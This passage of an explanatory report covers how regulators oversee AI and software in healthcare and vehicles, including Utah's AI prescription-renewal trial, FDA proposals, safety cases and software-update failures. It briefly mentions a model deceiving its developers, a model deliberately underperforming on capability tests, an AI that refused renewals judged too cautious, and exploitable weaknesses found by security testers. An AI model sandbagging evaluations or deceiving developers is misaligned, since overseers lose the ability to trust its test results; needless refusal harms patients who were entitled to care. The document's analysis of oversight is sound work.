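2. The AI sends renewals itself, and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards.
3. The AI sends renewals itself, and clinicians check a random sample.

Healthesystems reports that the original plan covered 250 patients in the first phase and the next 1,000 in the second, with a review of every decision. But 250 renewals across 191 drugs would average little more than one per drug. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the office must also approve the move. The second phase may have become looser, however, since Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only 10 percent of the cases in that phase.

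Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI-related risks or insure itself. A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and patients keep their right to sue. But the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

### Results and security

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 percent of these recommendations and asked for more information in the rest, and a second physician then reviewed those remaining cases. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. Because the second physician saw only cases the first had not approved, this second review could only raise the approval rate. Before the trial, Deseret News (2026) reported a company claim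 that the AI matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time.

The AI declined to renew in the other 28 percent of cases and passed them to a physician. Physicians considered 31 percent of these decisions too cautious.

The sample was small, and the results depend on the judgment of the company's own physicians, who assessed the information the AI had gathered and might not notice what a patient had left out. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the AI should also need access to the patient's health record. The state has started an independent review of the results.

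After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the reported disagreements between the AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits either.

Outside security testers found potential weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. A hard stop is good protection if it works outside the model, because users then cannot bypass it by persuading the model. But it covers only controlled substances, and other drugs can also be dangerous.

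### The case for staged permission and its critics

Doctronic argues that delays also hurt people, such as a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and risks a stroke (statement quoted by Medical Economics, 2026). Staged permission lets the state collect evidence while a physician can still stop a bad renewal. The public can read the agreement, and the state can end it at any time. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office may grant up to two extensions of 12 months.

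The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, called in April for the trial to be suspended immediately. It argued that every prescription renewal requires a clinical decision about side effects, drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. The board also objected that it had learned of the trial only after the trial began. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the trial is a doctor.

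The state refused to suspend the trial because physicians were still approving every renewal. It also said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The state has since set up a working group with the board. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

The state's answer is reasonable for the first phase, but the board's concern is much stronger once the AI acts alone. By the 3/n rule, 250 prescriptions without a serious error show only that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent. At 100,000 renewals a year, that could still mean up to 1,200 serious errors. Physicians may also agree with the AI out of complacency, which would inflate the agreement rates. The state could check for this by inserting known errors for them to catch, as the triage team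 does with its nurses.

Changing the AI is another problem, because the earlier results then come from a different version. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found it too cautious. That may help patients, but the company should at least rerun its old cases on the new version and return to full physician review until that version has its own record.

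The triage team could use the same staged approach if it also decides when the assistant will lose authority. For example, the assistant might start booking appointments alone after nurses have checked several thousand of its bookings. If it missed one emergency, or if the underlying model was updated to a new version, nurses would take charge of every booking again until the team had investigated the miss or tested the new version.

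## Getting the safety evidence reviewed by outsiders

Other developers need an independent review like the one Utah has started for Doctronic's AI. The people who know a product best usually want to sell it, and their customers can rarely check the evidence themselves.

Regulators have three main ways to check a company's work:

| Approach | What the regulator examines | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
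| Trusting the company | How the company develops and monitors its software | Before it sells its products, and at intervals afterwards | The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot |
| Self-certification | The company's declaration, and its evidence if the regulator asks | Usually after sales begin | US vehicle safety standards |
| Product review | Evidence about the particular product | Before sale | The FDA's review of medical devices |

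### Trusting the company

In July 2017 the FDA began testing an approach called precertification, or Pre-Cert. The US legal framework for medical devices dates from 1976, and the agency found it poorly suited to software that changes often. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA would assess the company instead of examining every aspect of every product. A company that showed a "culture of quality and organizational excellence" would get a shorter premarket review, and some low-risk products might skip it. In return, the company would monitor how its products performed in use.

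Nine companies joined, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Verily. The FDA could not easily take more, because a federal paperwork law requires an agency to get the White House budget office's approval before asking ten or more companies the same questions.

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes how the appraisals worked. Agency staff talked to each company's engineers, clinical experts, customer service teams and managers, and looked at the figures the company used to track its own work. The FDA identified 250 such measures from the companies, public comments and published research, in categories such as complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). It found these figures more informative than written procedures alone, which show what staff are supposed to do. A record of rollbacks, for example,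 shows how often a release went wrong. The most mature companies could point to occasions when a figure had led them to improve a device.

The agency was impressed by several practices from consumer software, including automated testing, A/B tests and live data on malfunctions. It concluded that existing law did not make full use of them.

The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a normal review. In the retrospective tests, staff took products the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the software paperwork with a summary of the appraisal. Either a brief statement that the company had passed or a detailed report could work, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered.

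In the prospective tests, volunteers submitted new products through De Novo, the route Apple had used for its watch's heart functions. The FDA planned to compare each normal review with a mock application based on the appraisal. The mock application did not affect the real decision.

The agency ended the pilot in September 2022, having decided that the model was "not practical to implement" under existing law. The final report describes both legal problems and problems with the evidence:

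| Legal problems | Problems with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Limiting the tests to nine companies and the De Novo route left few eligible devices | The first appraisals had no preset criteria, and their results were too vague to support a regulatory decision |
| The FDA could not require any data that existing law did not already require | Companies supplied different information, which the agency struggled to turn into a repeatable method |
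| Special conditions for a pilot device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot | An appraisal could not replace clinical and cybersecurity review for all moderate-risk devices |

Congress could remove the legal problems, and better criteria would make appraisals more consistent. But an appraisal of a company would still not show how patients use a particular product. Google's skilled researchers, for example, did not foresee how its eye-screening software would perform in Thai clinics. The pilot also assumed that rigorous processes produce safe software. Testing that would require comparing the harm caused by products from companies with good and bad appraisals, which was not possible with nine volunteer companies that had few eligible devices.

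Company appraisals are better at finding organisational failures. An appraisal of Uber's self-driving unit in 2017 would have found that it had no safety division or formal safety plan. The FDA suggested using appraisals to shorten product reviews, which could then focus on clinical performance, cybersecurity and other facts specific to the device. That is sensible, but the agency still wants Congress to change the law first.

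### Letting the company certify itself

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas, after certifying them itself. The Cybercab is a robotaxi with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day and announced it the next. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines the process and technical data behind the certification. The agency wants to know how much the certification depends on Tesla's decision that some federal standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

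A week later NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) describes several of them. One concerns the federal brake standard, which calls for a foot control, while the Cybercab has no brake pedal. NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. If so, removing them afterwards might break a rule against disabling required safety equipment. The order puts $139 million at stake (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*).

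Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer NHTSA's questions, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla responded, but its public filing is a single sentence calling the entire file "confidential business information". NHTSA can read the answers, but passengers, city officials and independent engineers have no way to judge Tesla's reasoning. Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of 2026.

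There is a reasonable case that the old standards do not suit a car that nobody drives, since it has little use for a brake pedal. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings in the past year to update its standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. But the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes. Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) notes that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi business, instead petitioned NHTSA and received approval in July. Petitioning first takes time, but it settles the legal question before passengers get into the car.

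Even if the audit clears Tesla, it won't show that the Cybercab drives safely, because the standards in dispute cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, not how well software handles a junction. The petition about speeding in school zones does concern driving behaviour, and it covers Cybercabs as well as Tesla's older robotaxis, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

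### Reviewing the product

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks 26 questions about how to review medical devices that use generative AI. On the page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

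The paper proposes to rate each function of a device on two axes. One is the activity, meaning how independently the function acts. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the activity axis, which are easier to compare using versions of the triage assistant:

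| Activity | Medical example | Version of the triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Calculates the risk of future heart trouble | Explains what a symptom can mean |
| Gives information that directs action | Urges someone to seek emergency care | Tells the user to call an ambulance or stay at home |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a prescription for a doctor to approve | Books an appointment after a nurse confirms it |
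| Acts alone | Prescribes a drug | Books the appointment itself |

Two functions that perform the same activity can differ greatly in risk, as some of the FDA's examples in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) show. The FDA rates advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash as low risk, and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency department visit as high risk. It considers autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

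The triage assistant belongs in the second row of the table, near the severe end of the consequences axis. It only provides information, but someone having a heart attack may stay at home because of it. The FDA may also rate functions for patients higher than those for professionals, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. Telling users to talk to their doctor would probably not lower the rating, since the agency intends to judge what the output leads people to do.

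A nurse reads each conversation during the pilot, but this does not change the assistant's position because the user has already seen the advice. If a nurse had to approve the advice first, the nurse would be the software's user, and a professional who could check it. If the assistant books appointments on its own, a nurse can cancel them, but booking a routine visit in three weeks for a person having a stroke is as dangerous as the wrong advice behind it.

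### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering evaluating generative AI through benchmarking followed by clinical confirmation. This is similar to medical training, where students take exams, practise under supervision and continue to be assessed, rather than being tested on every patient they might meet.

In benchmarking, the developer runs many test cases without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten abilities the tests might cover. For the triage assistant, the most important would be recognising emergencies, asking for missing information, admitting uncertainty, and giving the same answer when a user rewords the question. The assistant would also have to stay within its operating domain when users try to push it outside. Refusing too many legitimate questions or sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure. Developers would skip tests for abilities that their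 product does not need.

Clinical confirmation checks a product's performance in more realistic conditions. Options include running the product on past patients' records, testing it in conversations with trained actors, having clinicians judge real cases, and conducting a controlled trial. The FDA says not every product would need a trial that follows new patients.

The FDA wants developers to test the finished product, not just the model inside it. It also expects the people grading the answers to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer, and would apply the same rule to an AI grader. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that qualified third parties might run some of the tests and maintain the test data. This could prevent a company from choosing only the cases its product handles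 well. However, a third party that depends on the company for business may be reluctant to fail its product.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds much of this familiar, because device makers already verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it works for its users. Lenz doubts that new names will make this clearer. Lenz's larger criticism is that the paper does not explain how a developer should derive its pass mark when outputs vary and the product keeps changing.

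The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. Exams work for medical students partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually also talk with a patient. But in the UK experiment with ten medical scenarios, a model's exam scores did not predict how well people did when they used it. For a chatbot, clinical confirmation therefore matters more than exam results, especially when patients use it directly.

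### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for closer monitoring after release. The developer might rerun its benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks which later changes would need its permission and mentions change control plans as one option.

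Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has campaigned since 2024 for regulators to rely less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model in one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. These are good arguments, though the change would also save its clients money.

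Monitoring finds many failures only after they reach patients, and it may find rare ones very slowly. Suppose a clinician reviews 1,000 random conversations with the triage assistant every week. If one in 1,000 concerns an emergency, the clinician will see about one emergency a week and will need almost six years to see 299, the number the team can test before launch. The insurer could search its claims for people who went to hospital soon after the assistant told them to stay at home. That would be much faster, but it would miss anyone who died at home without treatment.

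More monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for a long trial if the worst likely error is a needless appointment. If the error could be a missed heart attack, the developer should have strong evidence first. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered other device makers a similar trade but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

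### Agents and unsettled questions

The FDA discusses AI agents separately in its discussion paper because they can plan several steps and use other software without a person checking each one. It asks whether agents need additional tests or oversight. A possible benchmark would test whether an agent detects when a tool has failed, stays within its limits and checks with a person before doing anything irreversible. Covington points out that the FDA proposes no separate rules for agents in the paper and that some agents may not count as devices.

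A developer can place its product on the grid, but the FDA has not specified how many test cases or what kind of study that position requires. The paper also doesn't connect the grid to the three existing classes of device risk. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and important guidance followed only years later.

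More than 500 people and organisations have commented, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them and exclude software that does not legally count as a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want the makers to be accountable for these products.

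A company doesn't have to wait for the new policy if it can limit what the model decides. Innolitics cites a product called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, although MedTech Dive reported that the agency had authorised no generative AI device. According to Innolitics, UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the result, under a clinician's supervision. The triage team could use the same design and let fixed rules choose among its four answers. A reviewer could then check every rule, although the model might still misunderstand a symptom before the rules apply.

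### How a safety case works

Developers need to explain what their safety evidence proves, whichever regulator reviews it. A safety case does this by connecting claims to evidence through an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, and evidence as something, such as a test result, that establishes a fact.

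A good safety case also records reasons why a claim might be false even if the evidence is correct. Safety engineers call these "defeaters". The team either answers each defeater with more evidence or shows that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the triage team claims that its pilot will have fewer than one uncorrected missed emergency a year. The claim depends on three others:

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Doubt |
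|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misses fewer than 1 percent of emergencies | It handled 299 written emergencies without a miss | A worse assistant would pass this test less than 5 percent of the time | Real users may describe their symptoms less clearly |
| Nurses catch at least 80 percent of the misses | They caught 48 of 60 inserted errors | The errors came from earlier versions of the assistant | Nurses who expect tests may look harder |
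| Nurses reach the user in time | They called back within 15 minutes in rehearsals | The rehearsals included nights and weekends | Some users will not answer, and some emergencies cannot wait |

The team expects about 120 emergencies a year in the pilot. If the assistant misses 1 percent of them, or 1.2 a year, and nurses correct 80 percent of those misses, 0.24 a year would remain uncorrected. That is about one uncorrected miss every four years, which supports the main claim.

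An outside reviewer should then try to break the argument. If real users leave out so much that the assistant misses 5 percent of emergencies, it will miss six a year. Nurses who catch 80 percent of those will leave 1.2 uncorrected, and the claim is false. The team therefore gains more from testing the assistant with volunteers than from adding another 299 clearly written cases. The nurses may also catch fewer of these misses if they find vague conversations hardest to judge.

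The safety case shows a reviewer which assumption matters most, which would be hard to see in a folder of test results, but it does not make the evidence any stronger.

### Laws on automated vehicles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before it may legally drive itself on public roads. The safety principles used in that decision must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than the average driver used in most crash comparisons. Each authorised vehicle needs a company that is responsible for how it drives, and the Act makes it a crime for that company to give false safety information or withhold important facts. The law reform bodies whose work led to the Act had recommended that companies submit a safety case with their application. The government says it plans to bring the full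 system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no equivalent federal approval. The SELF DRIVE Act bill would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case but would still let them certify their own vehicles. In April 2025, California's DMV proposed requiring applicants for driverless permits to submit a safety case.

Such rules help only if the regulator has engineers who can challenge a company's argument. The British standard is also open to dispute, because a regulator must decide how a careful and competent driver would behave in situations no test covers.

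### Safety cases for frontier models

Some AI developers and researchers want to use safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. They worry mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or deceiving its developers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

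One common type of safety argument is an inability argument, which claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. A developer might ask the model to carry out a series of cyberattacks and conclude from its failures that it poses little risk. The developer has to rule out other explanations for those failures. The testers may have given the model poor tools or instructions, or the model may have deliberately performed badly.

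Bloomfield and Rushby, whose eight-step description of safety engineering appears at the start, support the use of safety cases but warn that AI developers often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. A model that is harmless in a test may become dangerous once someone connects it to a hospital's ordering system. They also worry that developers do not explain clearly enough which risks they consider tolerable, and that the field lacks theories that would justify predicting a model's behaviour from tests, so even many good answers may provide little evidence about how it will handle a very different question.

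Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that much of the work on frontier models uses the term "safety case" without following the method. Developers tend to write the case after training, to justify a release, and argue that the model is safe because tests have not found a serious problem. Aircraft engineers base their confidence on decisions they made throughout development as well as on successful test flights. For a frontier model, such decisions could include changing the training data so that the model learns less about weapons.

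They also found mistakes in the structure of some safety cases. One published template uses test evidence as direct support for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no step explaining why the model's failures in a test mean that attackers would fail too.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that writing a safety case can harm a developer's reasoning, and argues that it would be better to concentrate on collecting evidence. This is a danger if a team assumes its model is safe and then looks for support. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", which safety engineers also reject, and that a proper safety case is itself a way of collecting evidence.

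The comparison with aircraft has limits, however. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, published in January 2026 by researchers at Australia's national science agency, points out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They cannot trace each ability to a design decision as aircraft engineers can, so their safety argument has to rely more on tests done after training. Developers can still record what they did during training to reduce a hazard, and then test whether it worked.

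The Australian researchers offer templates for several situations that older safety cases handle poorly. When nobody knows the correct answer, for instance, a developer can argue that its system is no worse than what people use now. The triage team could compare its assistant with the insurer's phone line, but it would first have to find out how many emergencies the phone line misses. Another template covers systems that keep changing. The researchers also propose checks by an independent body, a shared register of approved cases, and software that updates a safety case with new test results.

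Templates would help a company that has never written a safety case, and they would make cases easier to compare. They could also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking about their own product, a concern similar to Feakins and colleagues' warning against turning safety cases into fixed rules. The researchers demonstrate their method on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which is a useful example but does not show that the method would find a fatal hazard in a medical product.

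Companies have adopted general safety policies faster than they have shown that safety cases work. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary. These frameworks describe how a company plans to manage severe risks, but they need not include a safety case for any particular model. Even a good safety case about biological weapons would not support a claim that the same model recognises heart attacks, so the maker of a health product has to make that case itself.

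## Updating software after release

A safety case covers one version of a product, but software companies usually change their products soon after release. Frequent updating is probably their best safety tool, because a company can correct a fault in millions of machines within days, as Tesla did in its 2023 recall, without asking each owner to visit a workshop. But an update can also introduce a new fault into every machine at once.

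### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack, crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and emergency call lines failed in several US states.

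CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the failure. New Falcon program code goes through long tests, including a Microsoft certification programme. Between code releases, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules so that Falcon can quickly recognise new kinds of attack. The company classes these files as configuration data, and the certification tests used only the rule files that existed at the time of testing.

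The fault developed in several steps:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of rule, for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers did the same, and they worked.
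3. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific value for the 21st input.
4. A validator, the program that checks rule files before release, wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 inputs, and passed the file.
5. On customers' computers, Falcon looked for a 21st value in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. A bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list, would have prevented this, but the code had none.
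6. Falcon works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so its error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had released the file without a staged rollout. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed each time they started and could not download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

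CrowdStrike matched each failure with a change:

| Failure | Change | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The definition and the code disagreed about the number of inputs | The tool that builds Falcon compares the two numbers | In use from 27 July |
| Falcon had no bounds check | CrowdStrike added one | Written by 25 July, due to reach customers by 9 August |
| The tests never used a specific value for the 21st input | Tests use a specific value for every input, and every new rule goes through testing | In place by 6 August |
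| The validator assumed 21 inputs | The validator checks how many inputs Falcon really supplies | Due by 19 August |
| The file went out without stages | New rules go to successively larger groups, and customers can choose where and when to install them | In place by 6 August |

The first four changes deal with this fault and others like it. The staged rollout also limits the damage from faults nobody anticipated. A first stage of a few thousand computers would almost certainly have revealed the July fault within minutes, because the new rule crashed a machine as soon as Falcon applied it. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review Falcon's code.

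Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed. In May 2025 a judge let most of Delta's claims go ahead, including one of gross negligence, without deciding whether they were true. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a separate suit by airline passengers.

AI developers can make the mistake of testing data less thoroughly than code. Edits that look small, such as adding a sentence to a health assistant's instructions or replacing the medical documents it consults, can change the advice that every user receives. They need the same tests and staged release as a new model.

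### Updates to cars

Tesla has used remote updates to repair many faults. In 2022 its employees found during product testing that the automatic windows in some cars could pinch someone because they did not always reverse properly when obstructed. Tesla issued a recall and fixed the windows with an update. CBT News reported that the recall covered more than a million cars and that Tesla knew of no injuries.

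Late on a Saturday in October 2021, Tesla released a faulty update to customers who were trying an early version of Full Self-Driving, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). After the update, two of a car's chips could lose contact when the car woke from a standby mode. The software then sometimes misjudged the speed of nearby vehicles, which could set off false collision warnings or make the car brake suddenly.

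Customers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On cars that had, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault that evening, tested a correction overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. By Friday, all but 17 of the 11,704 cars had the correction. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

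Tesla repaired the fault quickly, and the limited release kept it out of most of the company's cars. But some drivers temporarily lost emergency braking, and the people driving behind them had not volunteered to test the software. Tesla also relied on customers to notice the fault, which works for sudden braking but less well for faults that people ignore or blame on something else.

A less obvious fault was much more widespread in 2026. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* describes a software version that could blank the reversing camera's image for up to 11 seconds. A car reversing at 3 miles per hour travels about 48 feet in that time. NHTSA (2026) put the number of cars at 218,868. Tesla began sending out a fix on 11 April, before it had finished investigating, and decided on a recall on 27 April. *Tesla Backup Cameras Repaired Before Recall Announced*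 reports that 99.92 percent of the cars had the fix well before recall letters were due to be mailed.

By 1 May, Tesla had found 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the camera, but no collisions, according to the recall software company BizzyCar. That is about one claim or report for every 7,500 cars, so a first stage of the rollout to 1,000 cars would probably have produced none. If the cars had automatically recorded how long the camera image took to appear, the same 1,000 cars might have revealed the fault in a day.

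### China's rules and the Xiaomi crash

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, had been selling cars for about a year when one of its SU7 sedans crashed on 29 March 2025, killing three people. The car was using driver assistance as it approached a lane closed off by barriers. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the system detected the obstacle, alerted the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over, kept braking and steered, but the car hit a concrete post at about 60 miles per hour.

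China had already tightened its rules on updates a month earlier. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's summary, explains that a notice of 25 February 2025 divides updates to connected cars into four kinds:

| Update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update with the regulators |
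| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the changed product, then file |
| Concerns autonomous driving | Get a permit under the rules for admitting new vehicles |
| Repairs a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules, and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

The notice also added driver-assistance details to the list of main parameters, so a substantial change to a driver-assistance system may need a permit. Carmakers must tell owners what an update will change and get their consent before installing it. The notice's technical annex, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南* (gov.cn), requires carmakers to verify each update's functions and code, give it a unique identifier, and keep both the original and the updated software. Investigators can use these records to establish which version a car was running when it crashed.

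On 16 April, after the crash, the industry ministry explained the rules to nearly 60 representatives, mostly from carmakers. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans ‘smart, autonomous’ driving terms from car ads* (2025) carries a Reuters account based on a transcript. Carmakers could no longer use remote updates to test and improve driver assistance in customers' cars without approval, and had to do enough testing of their own first. They also could not advertise these systems as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". The European Transport Safety Council's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025) describes the limits on updates as a ban on public beta testing, meaning the use of customers to test unfinished software.

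The transcript sounds stricter than the written notice, which requires only a filing for an update that doesn't change the main parameters. The difference matters in an emergency, because a fault like Tesla's sudden braking could stay on the road longer if every correction had to wait for approval. Analysts also told Reuters that the rules would raise costs and slow development. The penalties, however, are light for a large carmaker. CMS notes that the notice sets none of its own, and that under the general recall rules, a company that fails to file and then ignores an order to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000).

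Nothing in the reported sequence of events in the Xiaomi crash suggests a faulty update. The driver had only seconds to act after taking over, which is a problem of supervision. The rules on advertising address part of that problem, because someone who believes a car drives itself is less likely to be ready to take over.

China has since turned more of its policy into binding standards. One on vehicle software updates took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the market research firm ResearchInChina. A second, for driver assistance, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for how the systems function, what data they record, how they communicate with drivers and how carmakers train users. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that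 compliance involves track tests, road trials and document reviews. The ministry began work on this standard in 2024, so it was not simply a reaction to the crash. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a third standard, for self-driving cars, which takes effect in July 2027.

According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, four agencies began a one-year enforcement campaign in August 2026 to check whether carmakers have tested driver assistance adequately and whether their marketing matches what the cars can do. In October the agencies proposed further rules on validating vehicle software.

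### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a medical device maker normally needs a new FDA review before significantly changing a device. With a predetermined change control plan, it can get permission for particular changes in advance. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) says such plans may be especially useful for AI devices designed to change over time.

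The FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and another version in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts a plan should contain: a description of the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one model of camera, and wants to add a second model later. Its plan might read as follows:

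- **Change:** The software will accept photographs from the second camera. Its purpose, patients and users will stay the same.
- **Method:** The company will collect 2,000 photographs taken with the second camera at five clinics, and will use none of them for training. It will release the new version only if the software detects at least 90 percent of diseased eyes and rejects no more than 5 percent of photographs as unclear. The new version must also pass the original test for the first camera.
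- **Impact:** Photographs from the second camera may be darker, so the software could miss disease or send more patients for a repeat visit. The two limits in the method address these risks.

If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the plan does not permit the release, and the company cannot lower the pass mark to 85 percent and try again.

A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use, such as adding glaucoma detection. Letting patients use the software at home would fall outside this plan because the FDA reviewed a product for clinics. A general promise to "improve the algorithm" would too, because nobody could tell in advance what to test. The FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

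These plans suit a company that controls its own algorithm. The eye-screening company decides when to retrain its software, chooses the data and can keep the old version for as long as it likes. The maker of a triage assistant may instead rent a general-purpose model from a supplier that replaces it every few months. The supplier may change the training data, safety rules and style of answers all at once, without giving details. The maker can't describe those changes in advance because it doesn't know what they will be.

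A developer could write a change control plan that allows any successor model that passes a fixed set of tests, but a new model may behave differently in ways those tests do not measure. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks, according to RAPS. Lenz says current quality rules call for new verification after a design change, whereas the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. Lenz thinks change control plans could help, but the quality rules may also need updating.

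Such a plan is more practical if fixed rules determine the level of urgency, as in UpDoc's design. Tests can then focus on whether a new model extracts the same symptoms as the old one, which is a much narrower question than whether all its advice is safe.

### A procedure for releasing updates

The triage team can follow the same five steps whether it is replacing the model or editing the instructions:

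1. **Pin the version.** The team requests a specific dated version of the model, not whatever the supplier currently offers under the same name. It also records the versions of the instructions, documents, tools and filters. Running a small set of fixed cases every day helps to reveal changes that the supplier has not announced.
2. **Rerun the safety tests.** The new version has to handle the 299 written emergencies, plus new cases that the developers have not seen. The team also compares the two versions case by case. If they disagree about urgency in 12 cases, a clinician reads all 12, even if the overall score has not changed.
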